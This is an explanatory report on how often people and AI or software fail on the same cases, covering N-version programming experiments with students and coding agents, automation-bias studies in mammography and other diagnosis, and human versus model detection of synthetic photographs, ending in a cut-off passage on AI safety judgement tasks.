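Forecasts of the benefits of better AI often leave out how the AI's performance affects the people reviewing its output. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which an AI flags possible errors in US food assistance payments and people correct them. One analysis varies the share of detectable errors that the AI flags from 60% to 100%, while reviewers always correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Another varies the reviewers' success rate while the AI's detection rate stays at 80%. Neither lets the reviewers' success rate depend on the AI's detection rate. When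 both are 80%, the process corrects 64% of detectable errors. If the AI flagged every detectable error but reviewers became careless and corrected only 64% of them, the process would still correct 64%.

### Influences that reach both channels

The sequential model describes one channel influencing the other while they work on a case. Salako and Strigini's generalisation of the Littlewood–Miller model, which drops the independent sampling assumption, covers unpredictable influences on how the channels are built. Once the outcomes of these influences are fixed, the programs again fail independently on any given case. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives Salako and Strigini's main formula, which includes the third term mentioned earlier:

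P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + average over cases of the covariance due to shared influences

If both teams work in the same way, the covariance that a shared influence creates on each case is a variance, so it cannot be negative. Popov and Littlewood's result for shared test sets therefore extends to any shared influence. On average, giving each team its own independent draw of the influence, such as a separately chosen compiler, is at least as good as having them share one. If the teams work differently, the effect depends on whether the influence changes the difficulty of each case in the same direction for both. A shorter deadline probably makes both programs more likely to fail on every case, which raises the joint failure rate. An influence that hinders one team on the cases where it helps the other lowers that rate, so removing it would be a mistake.

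These comparisons hold only if each program's probability of failing on each case stays the same. That is rarely true when one team sends the other questions or suggestions. Salako and Strigini found no general rule for whether such communication helps.

Showing a radiologist the program's output is a similar kind of communication, and its contribution to joint failures follows from the sequential model. In a class of equally difficult cases:

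P(both fail | x) = P(Hf | x) × P(Mf | x) + P(Mf | x) × (1 − P(Mf | x)) × t(x)

For the difficult cancers in the table, the product of the two miss rates is 0.605 × 0.41 = 24.8%, and the last term adds 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.50 = 12.1%. The radiologist and the program therefore miss the same 36.9% of these cancers. A positive t always raises joint failures above the product. The radiologist may still miss fewer cancers than without the program, because correct prompts help.

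If the program always gives the same output for a given image, P(Mf | x) is either 0 or 1, so the last term is zero. The output still influences the radiologist by changing which images they miss. The radiologist's difficulty function measured without the program therefore no longer applies, and multiplying it by the program's failure probability on each image gives the wrong joint failure rate. A clinic can avoid this by having radiologists record a decision before they see the output, as in the German screening study.

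## Experiments with independently written programs

The difficulty models predict that separately written programs will fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, but experiments are needed to measure how much more often. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known attempt. They studied *N-version programming*, in which a system runs several separately written programs on the same input and uses the majority answer. Engineers had already put pairs of programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signalling. Some supporters argued that using several versions would reduce the testing each one needed, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

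### Twenty-seven programs and a million cases

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read the positions of radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email.

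Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set of 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a reference program. The reference program had already handled several million cases in an earlier experiment.

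Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%, and the average was about 700. On 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of cases** | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some coincidences would happen even if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test tries to refute, was that the failures are independent in the unconditional sense. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the programs' failure rates. Under the null hypothesis, the probabilities that no program fails on a case, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are:

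P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = sum over all programs i of pᵢ × P₀ / (1 − pᵢ)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the observed failure rates, this gives about 127 cases in a million, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also quotes. The actual number was ten times as high. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation of the count, about 11, and got a z statistic of 100.51. If the null hypothesis were true, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time, so they rejected the hypothesis.

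Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to attribute to chance. They occurred on 704 of the million cases, when fewer than one would be expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

The test does not address conditional independence. Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, the excess of coincident failures alone is not evidence that the students copied. Contact between the students is also an unlikely explanation, because the universities are about 3,000 miles apart and every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

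### Shared mistakes and shared failures

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some were the same mistake made by different students. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

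However, the same mistake in several programs does not always cause many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

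Different mistakes can also cause programs to fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some coincident failures to apparently unrelated errors that occurred because certain special inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution at once. They concluded that minor changes in how the students worked would probably not have helped much.

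This supports the idea that difficulty lies partly in the task, and so do the students' own reports. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. An ambiguous specification can also cause common faults, but Knight and Leveson had revised theirs after problems in the earlier experiment and did not think it had caused any of the common faults. In other projects the specification clearly did cause them. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a reactor protection project with experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland, where every fault that remained when the teams compared their programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements.

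### The dispute over the method

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes N-version programming as a development process with diversity requirements, rules for isolating teams and protocols for communicating with them. The critics believed that the 1986 programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

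In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis himself had published. Their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, against 27% in an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly's test cases may have been unusually difficult. The 200 acceptance cases were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own programs.

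The critics also pointed out that the specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 for their own flight-control experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to differ. The critics' own experiments had also used students. A California participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that had failures in common with one by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

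The most important disagreement was over whether to count identical faults or joint failures. In the flight-control experiment, the critics found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, and they presented this as a different result from Knight and Leveson's. But they had not counted joint failures or tested for independence. Different faults can make programs fail on the same case, so a low number of identical faults does not show that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson also noted that independence was rejected in a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part.

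The critics were right that a better process can reduce coincident failures. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that used a stricter version of the critics' method. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, and no fault had occurred in more than two programs. A majority vote is safe when at most one program is faulty, whether or not failures are independent. This supports making fewer mistakes, but it does not justify multiplying failure rates to estimate how often programs fail together.

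Bishop also explains why the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case. Many of its results combine several conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any of them is true. If a program wrongly computes one condition as false, the result is wrong only when all the others are false, and that depends on the case, not on who wrote the program. Two programs with unrelated errors therefore tend to fail on the same cases. Bishop estimates that this could raise the rate of joint failures to ten or even a hundred times the product of the programs' individual failure rates. The effect can be seen as another source of varying difficulty, and its size depends on the task.

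### How much voting helped

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that, across all possible groups of three from the 27 programs, a majority vote is on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives more exact figures: on average, a single program failed on 698 cases in a million and a group of three on 37, which is 19 times fewer. But the single-program average depends heavily on the worst program. Without that program, the figures are 354 and 32, an elevenfold improvement.

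If the programs' failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about one case in a million, so most of the benefit expected from multiplying their failure rates did not appear. The results also varied widely, with some groups of three considerably less reliable than some single programs. No group could improve on the six programs that never failed.

The improvement is hard to predict for another project. The NASA experiment tested its 20 programs under six sets of conditions, and groups of three were between 2 and 64 times as reliable as single programs. Les Hatton argued that three ordinary programs are a better investment than one excellent program, and that their advantage grows as programs improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time, the advantage tended to grow, as Hatton had argued. In the NASA data, however,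 it tended to be smaller under the conditions where the programs were more reliable.

### The same task for coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. An agent consists of a language model and software that lets it edit files and run programs. They combined five such software systems with various models to make 23 agents, and asked each agent to write the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Every agent received the original specification and fifteen worked examples. The entry test, the number of cases and the definition of failure were the same as in 1986.

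Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Twelve of the other 21 produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave wrong answers. Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to correct a program that failed the test.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). The observed number was 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. This smaller ratio doesn't mean the agents were more diverse than the students, because one program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

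The Python programs and the Pascal programs also had exactly 419 joint failures each. Since there were 429 joint failures overall, at least two programs in each language failed on at least 399 of them. Changing the language therefore did little to change which cases were hard. Using different agent systems did not guarantee different failures either. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

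Most of these failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, which involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes decided that the points did not fit when they did.

Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The condition about circles is one of the hard parts, because it has one correct meaning and the programs got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues found ambiguity in two other conditions, which don't specify whether to compare one angle or another with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer in borderline cases because the specification requires programs to compare numbers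 with limited precision.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

One widespread mistake may explain almost all of the 130.99. In their counts, 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. Suppose that all 18 fail on the same 419 cases. Then the 5,406 groups that include at least two of the 18 all fail on those cases. Averaged over all groups of three, this alone would produce 130.96 failures. Voting therefore seems to have removed almost all failures except those caused by the shared mistake.

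The reduction from 387 to 131 is also largely due to the program with 10,469 failures, which a vote almost always overrules. The other 47 programs averaged 173. Voting protected well against an unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that more than a third of the programs seem to share.

Nogueira and colleagues found similar limits with their contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected under independence. Using different languages or prompts made much less difference than using different models. But no combination beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed a basic check. The models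 tested were mostly small or older, so results may differ for newer ones.

### From programs to people who judge cases

Ron and colleagues used the same specification as Knight and Leveson, so the two experiments come close to comparing people with models. The students and the agents both made mistakes in geometry and had trouble comparing angles with limited precision. But Ron and colleagues did not run the students' programs on their own test cases, so nobody can calculate from the two experiments how often a student's program and an agent's program would fail together. The students who compared cosines show that similar mistakes are a poor guide to how often programs fail together.

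Even that comparison would concern the programs people write, not the judgements they make. A program repeats its programmer's mistake on every case the mistake affects, but a radiologist judges each mammogram separately and may miss a tumour through a lapse of attention. Experiments with programs cannot show how common such lapses are.

Joint failures are also harder to notice when there are only two possible answers. Joseph objected that two programs that fail on the same case may give different wrong answers, which the system can detect. This is possible when each case has 241 results. But when a radiologist and a model both miss a cancer, they give the same answer, so no disagreement prompts anyone to look again.

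The size of the excess also does not carry over from programs to people. For the average pair of programs from the two universities, the joint failure rate was about 30 times the product of the individual failure rates. Such a ratio is possible only because the programs rarely failed. In the German screening study, the average radiologist missed 23.5% of cancers and the model missed 11.3%, so their joint miss rate can be at most 4.3 times the product. At that limit, which would be a low ratio for two of the students' programs, the radiologist would catch none of the cancers that the model missed.

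## Experiments with people using an automated detection aid

The sequential model needs two rates that only experiments with people can supply: how often radiologists miss cancers that the program has marked, P(Hf | Ms), and how often they miss cancers that it has not marked, P(Hf | Mf). The difference between them is t. Much of the data on both rates comes from a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a program that US regulators approved in 1998, long before developers used deep learning to analyse mammograms. The trial's results therefore don't describe current software. But every reader in the trial judged every case both with and without the program, and in 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues knew of no other study that had done this.

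### A trial with almost no average effect

Taylor and colleagues recruited 30 radiologists and 20 other trained readers for their trial. The 180 cases included 60 cancers, of which screening had found 40 and missed 20. The two readings of each case were at least a week apart, in random order. Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without prompts and 24.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

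Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, split these rates by whether the program had marked the cancer.

| | Missed without prompts | Missed with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Program marked the cancer** (45 cancers) | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| **Program failed to mark it** (15 cancers) | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| **All 60 cancers** | 24.7% | 24.2% |

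With prompts, t was 0.594 − 0.124 = 0.47. The same readers had a gap of 0.43 when they worked without the program, because the cancers it missed were hard for people too. About nine tenths of t therefore came from difficulty rather than from reliance on the program.

The prompts could have reduced missed cancers much more than they did. Without prompts, readers missed 24.7% of cancers. The program had marked some of these (10.5% of all cancers) and missed the rest (14.3%). If readers had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise decided as before, their miss rate would have fallen by 10.5 percentage points, but it fell by only half a point. In 279 instances, readers with prompts still missed a cancer that the program had correctly marked. They complained of many false prompts and sometimes dismissed a correct one as false.

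Some evidence suggests that the prompts influenced decisions. Readers gave different answers on their two readings of the same cancer about 14% of the time. If the prompts had no effect, changes for the better and for the worse should be equally common, however hard the cancer was to detect. For cancers that the program had marked, 147 decisions were better with prompts and 113 were worse. For cancers it had missed, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The difference between marked and missed cancers is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treats the decisions as independent even though 50 readers judged the same few cancers.

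The clearest effect was on decisions about healthy women. When the program placed no prompts on a normal mammogram, readers recalled 9.7% of the women, compared with 15.5% when they judged the same films without the program. Readers seem to have treated the lack of prompts as reassurance, which helps when the woman is healthy but is harmful when the program has missed a cancer.

### More cancers that the program missed

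Fifteen cancers are too few for a good estimate of P(Hf | Mf), so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. The set included 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. It had placed prompts only in the wrong areas on 11 of these and no prompts on the other nine. The films came from a collection that the manufacturer had used to train the program, so the cancers it still missed may be unusually hard to detect.

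The researchers didn't want readers to notice that the program was now doing much worse, so they kept the set the same size as before and included about as many correctly marked cancers. This seems to have worked. Of the ten readers who later returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer were distracting.

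Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with prompts and caught only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the prompts or the cases were responsible, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge the same films without prompts. They caught 68%. After six experienced readers re-examined the 30 cancers, the researchers concluded that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. The table shows the other 24.

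| | Missed without prompts | Missed with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked correctly** (10 cancers) | 10% | 19% |
| **Prompts only in the wrong areas** (9 cancers) | 33% | 45% |
| **No prompts** (5 cancers) | 46% | 67% |

Combining the last two rows gives a P(Hf | Mf) of about 53%, compared with 38% for readers who worked without the program on the same cancers. If the two groups of readers were otherwise alike, the program's failures added 15 percentage points to the miss rate. Difficulty still accounts for most of t, because the gap in readers' miss rates between cancers the program missed and those it marked was 28 points without prompts and 34 with them.

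The program's failures may not account for the whole 15 points. In the top row, the group with prompts missed 19% of the cancers the program marked correctly, while the other group missed 10%, although correct prompts should not make readers miss more cancers. With ten cancers this difference was not significant, but the group with prompts also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% compared with 14%. A general reluctance to recall women in that group would explain both differences. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. If general reluctance added 9 points on every kind of cancer, the program's failures added only about 6.

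The increase was largest, at 21 points, for cancers with no prompts at all. Researchers watching readers at work saw some use the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall, although the designers meant prompts only to direct attention. Readers may have reinterpreted an ambiguous feature they had already noticed, or searched unmarked films less carefully. In their 2005 overview, Alberdi and colleagues considered both explanations plausible but had found no evidence of less careful searching.

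### Opposite effects in different groups

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the original trial to see whether the aid affected readers differently, even though its average effect was near zero. They measured each reader's *discriminating ability*, which is the share of cancers the reader recalled without prompts minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled without prompts. A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy women scores 0.6, while one who recalls women at random scores about zero. The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

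The researchers then used *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to fit one equation for decisions without prompts and another for decisions with them. Each equation estimates the probability that a reader with a given discriminating ability recalls a cancer of a given difficulty. The equations could include squares, cubes and products of ability and difficulty, so that the effect of difficulty could depend on the reader. A stepwise procedure kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The difference between the two probabilities is the estimated effect of prompts for each combination of reader and cancer.

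The results suggested splitting the readers at a discriminating ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With prompts, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six most discriminating readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

These effects nearly cancel because the groups differ greatly in size. The 44 readers made about 1,980 decisions on the easier cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points means about 32 more correct decisions. The six readers made about 90 decisions on the harder cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points means 13 fewer. The net gain of 19 is close to the trial's overall reduction of 17 misses in about 3,000 decisions. The same program could do net harm in a service with more readers like those six, or more hard cancers. The conditional rates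 in the sequential model may therefore depend on the reader as well as the class of cancer.

The gain for the larger group is small, and the loss for the smaller group is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the results, and they selected the six readers by their scores without prompts, which partly reflect luck. Those six caught 40% of the harder cancers without prompts and about 26% with them, while the other 44 readers caught 29% without prompts. If the six owed their lead on these cancers entirely to luck, they would probably have fallen to about 30% on a second reading even without prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this effect mattered much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader caught, but the p-value was 0.08, so the lack of significance is only weak support for their view.

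### Reader studies with current systems

Many newer studies report only averages. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore judged 500 mammograms with and without an AI program. The consultants caught 68.5% of cancers without it and 70.5% with it. If the program marked 85% of the cancers, for example, the same 2-point improvement could come from a 5-point gain on those cancers and a 15-point loss on the ones it missed.

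In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians used voice recordings and basic patient information to assign patients to one of seven categories, six voice disorders and healthy. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their answers alongside the category chosen by a language model that accepts audio. Any wrong category counted as an error, not only missed disease. The clinicians' error rate fell from 44.8% to 30.0% on cases the model got right and rose from 61.4% to 70.1% on cases it got wrong.

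The gap between the two rates grew from 17 to 40 percentage points, so more than half of the final gap appeared only after the clinicians saw the model's answer. A second look at the case can't easily explain this, because clinicians who were right changed their answer only 5.1% of the time when the model agreed, but switched to the model's answer in 24 of 102 assessments when it was wrong. The model still helped overall because it was right in two thirds of the assessments. If a correct answer always reduced errors by 14.7 points and a wrong one always added 8.7, the model would help as long as it was right more than 37% of the time.

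The increase was much larger in a mammography study with a current commercial program. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers judge 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. The median reader missed 29% of those 14 without AI and 61% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which gave them a kind of evidence that Alberdi and colleagues lacked. On cancers the AI had missed, readers paused to look at a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues believe readers searched less and so overlooked some cancers. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems small compared with a doubling of the miss rate, so readers may also have reinterpreted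 features they had seen.

On normal mammograms where the AI had placed false prompts, the median reader's false-alarm rate fell from 79% without AI to 61% with it. If readers had followed the prompts, the rate would have risen. Everyone completed the round without AI first, so readers may have become more reluctant to recall by the second round, which would also have made them miss more cancers. Alternatively, weak prompts may have reassured them. The program scores each prompt out of 100 and displays those scoring 10 or more. In a normal case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, no prompt scored above 35, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

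The table compares the error rates in these studies, with and without the aid.

| | Machine right, without aid | Machine right, with aid | Machine wrong, without aid | Machine wrong, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British trial** | 14% | 12% | 57% | 59% |
| **Alberdi and colleagues, follow-up** | 10% | 19% | 38% | 53% |
| **Hou and colleagues** | 45% | 30% | 61% | 70% |
| **Taib and colleagues** | – | – | 29% | 61% |

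In all four comparisons, people made more errors with the aid than without it when the machine was wrong, by 2 to 32 percentage points. The smallest increase was in the British trial, the only one with a random order of conditions, so the larger increases may partly reflect differences between groups or between rounds. Readers may also trust current programs more than they trusted the one in the British trial, which gave many false prompts. These studies cannot separate the two explanations.

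A high error rate on cases that an aid got wrong does not by itself show that the aid caused the errors, because the same people might have failed on those cases without it. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' final diagnoses were wrong in 94 of the 120 observations (78%) where the model's prediction was wrong. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed.

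### Errors planted by the experimenters

Experimenters can reduce the problem of difficulty by choosing which cases get wrong advice, so that the wrong advice need not fall on the hardest cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the sequential model, t was about 0.60 for the inexperienced readers and 0.37 for the very experienced ones.

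Planted errors do not always have such a strong effect. In a Milan study, researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. People can also be more sceptical of a program than of a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues found that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the program rather than from a person.

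Experiments that plant errors at random in the aid's output are better at measuring how the aid influences people than at predicting how often a person and an aid will fail as a pair in real use. A real aid tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people, and planting errors at random removes that connection.

### Differences between tests and clinics

In the mammography studies above, between a third and two thirds of the women had cancer, compared with under 1% in screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared the original screening decisions with radiologists' decisions in a test that contained many cancers. The original readers had caught markedly fewer of the cancers but raised markedly fewer false alarms. Miss rates in a clinic may therefore be higher than in these experiments, both when the program succeeds and when it fails, but t could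 be either higher or lower.

Readers in a test also know that their decisions will not affect a patient, whereas in ordinary screening they can consult earlier mammograms and colleagues, and have more time to learn what a program tends to miss. According to Hall, the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had little experience with AI. The AI in that study also missed 35% of the cancers, whereas the program in the German screening study missed 11%. Readers who noticed this might trust the program less than they would in a clinic. Those who didn't notice, like some of the readers in the 2004 study, would trust it as much as usual even though it was unusually unreliable.

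Machine failures are rare, which also limits precision, and recruiting more readers helps little. For the 15 cancers that the program missed in the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 63% for the miss rate with prompts. That interval treats nearly 750 decisions as independent, but they concern only 15 cancers. If the miss rates of individual cancers vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 15 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, even if thousands of readers judge each one. Collecting a larger sample of missed cancers is hard without enriching the set. At the rates in the German study, finding 100 cancers that the program had missed would require screening about 118,000 women.

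## Studies in which people and models judged the same cases separately

Researchers can remove the influence of a detection aid by having people and a model judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. They can then count the cases both got wrong and calculate the covariance directly. Any covariance should come from differences between the cases, so this design comes closest to testing the prediction that cases hard for one channel are also hard for the other.

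The model must not be given the person's answers either. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a clinical trial of a language model. When the model answered after the doctor, it repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### Calculating the covariance from paired errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals make such a comparison on their own cases before adopting a language model. They know of no hospital that has published the results of such a comparison. Their paper is conceptual and illustrates the idea with an invented audit of 1,000 cases.

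| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

covariance = 0.015 − 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0079

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases. Both are wrong on 15, which is 2.1 times as many.

The raw covariance is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the error rates. Here an excess of 0.8 percentage points doubles the joint error rate. If each channel were wrong on 35% of cases, the same excess would only raise the joint rate from 12.3% to 13.0%. Researchers therefore often report the correlation, which for error rates *a* and *b* is:

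correlation = covariance / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

In the invented audit, the correlation is only 0.10, although the joint error rate is twice the product of the two separate error rates. A low correlation therefore doesn't justify multiplying error rates, especially when errors are rare. Publishing all four cells of the table lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### Real and synthetic photographs

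Courts, insurers and online shops have to decide whether photographs of damaged goods are genuine. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes over such goods, and made six synthetic counterparts of each, one with each of six image generators. Each of 136 volunteers with no forensic training judged ten real and ten synthetic images. Four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images.

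People were wrong 36% of the time on real images and 35% of the time on synthetic ones. The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but they called between 42% and 68% of the synthetic images real. Across 999 images with usable answers from at least one person and all four models, people's correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' correctness correlated with one another's at 0.66 to 0.84.

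The errors of people and models overlap considerably, although Tan and colleagues call them "largely uncorrelated". The majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. The models' majority alone was wrong on another 18.8%, and the people's majority alone on 10.4%. If both were right on all the other images, the people's majority was wrong on 25.6% in total and the models' on 34.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 8.7% of images, so the covariance is 6.5 percentage points and the correlation is 0.31.

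The results for each generator show where much of this covariance comes from. The table gives the shares of synthetic images that people and models each mistook for real. The last column is the product of the two rates for each generator, averaged across generators.

| Image generator | People miss | Models miss, on average | Both miss, if independent within each generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 51.5% | 94.1% | 48.5% |
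| Flux-2-Max | 49.0% | 80.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 47.5% | 85.2% | 40.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 37.6% | 59.7% | 22.4% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 16.9% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Average | 34.9% | 55.9% | 25.5% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 19.5%, so differences between generators alone add 6 percentage points to the joint miss rate. One of the proofs in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* assumes that errors are independent given the true label. That assumption fails here, because all these images have the same true label (synthetic) and the errors are still not independent.

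The person and the models sometimes failed for different reasons. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural lighting and textures. A volunteer judged it synthetic, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt toast with good tomatoes.

People and models also did badly on different subjects, though the difference was mostly in false alarms. People did worst on receipts, the category on which Gemini 3 Flash did best. They wrongly called 51% of the real receipts synthetic, often because of creases, but missed only 29% of the synthetic ones, compared with 35% of synthetic images overall.

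Tan and colleagues did not test a rule for combining the answers. A judge who always knew which majority to believe would have been right on 84.8% of images. Suppose instead that an image were flagged whenever either the person or the model called it synthetic. Adding an average model to one person would then reduce the share of missed synthetic images from about 35% to 25.5%, by the calculation in the table. It would add no false alarms, because the models raised none. But on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the miss rate would fall only from 51.5% to 48.5%.

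These figures depend on how readily the models call an image synthetic. When Tan and colleagues used the models' answers and stated confidence to rank the images, Gemini 3 Flash placed a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A lower threshold for calling an image synthetic would let it catch more synthetic images but also make it mislabel some real ones, and would change every cell of the error table.

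### Questions about AI safety

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. The questions came from eight sets of tasks, such as deciding whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The committee's answer to each question was the most common answer among three people.

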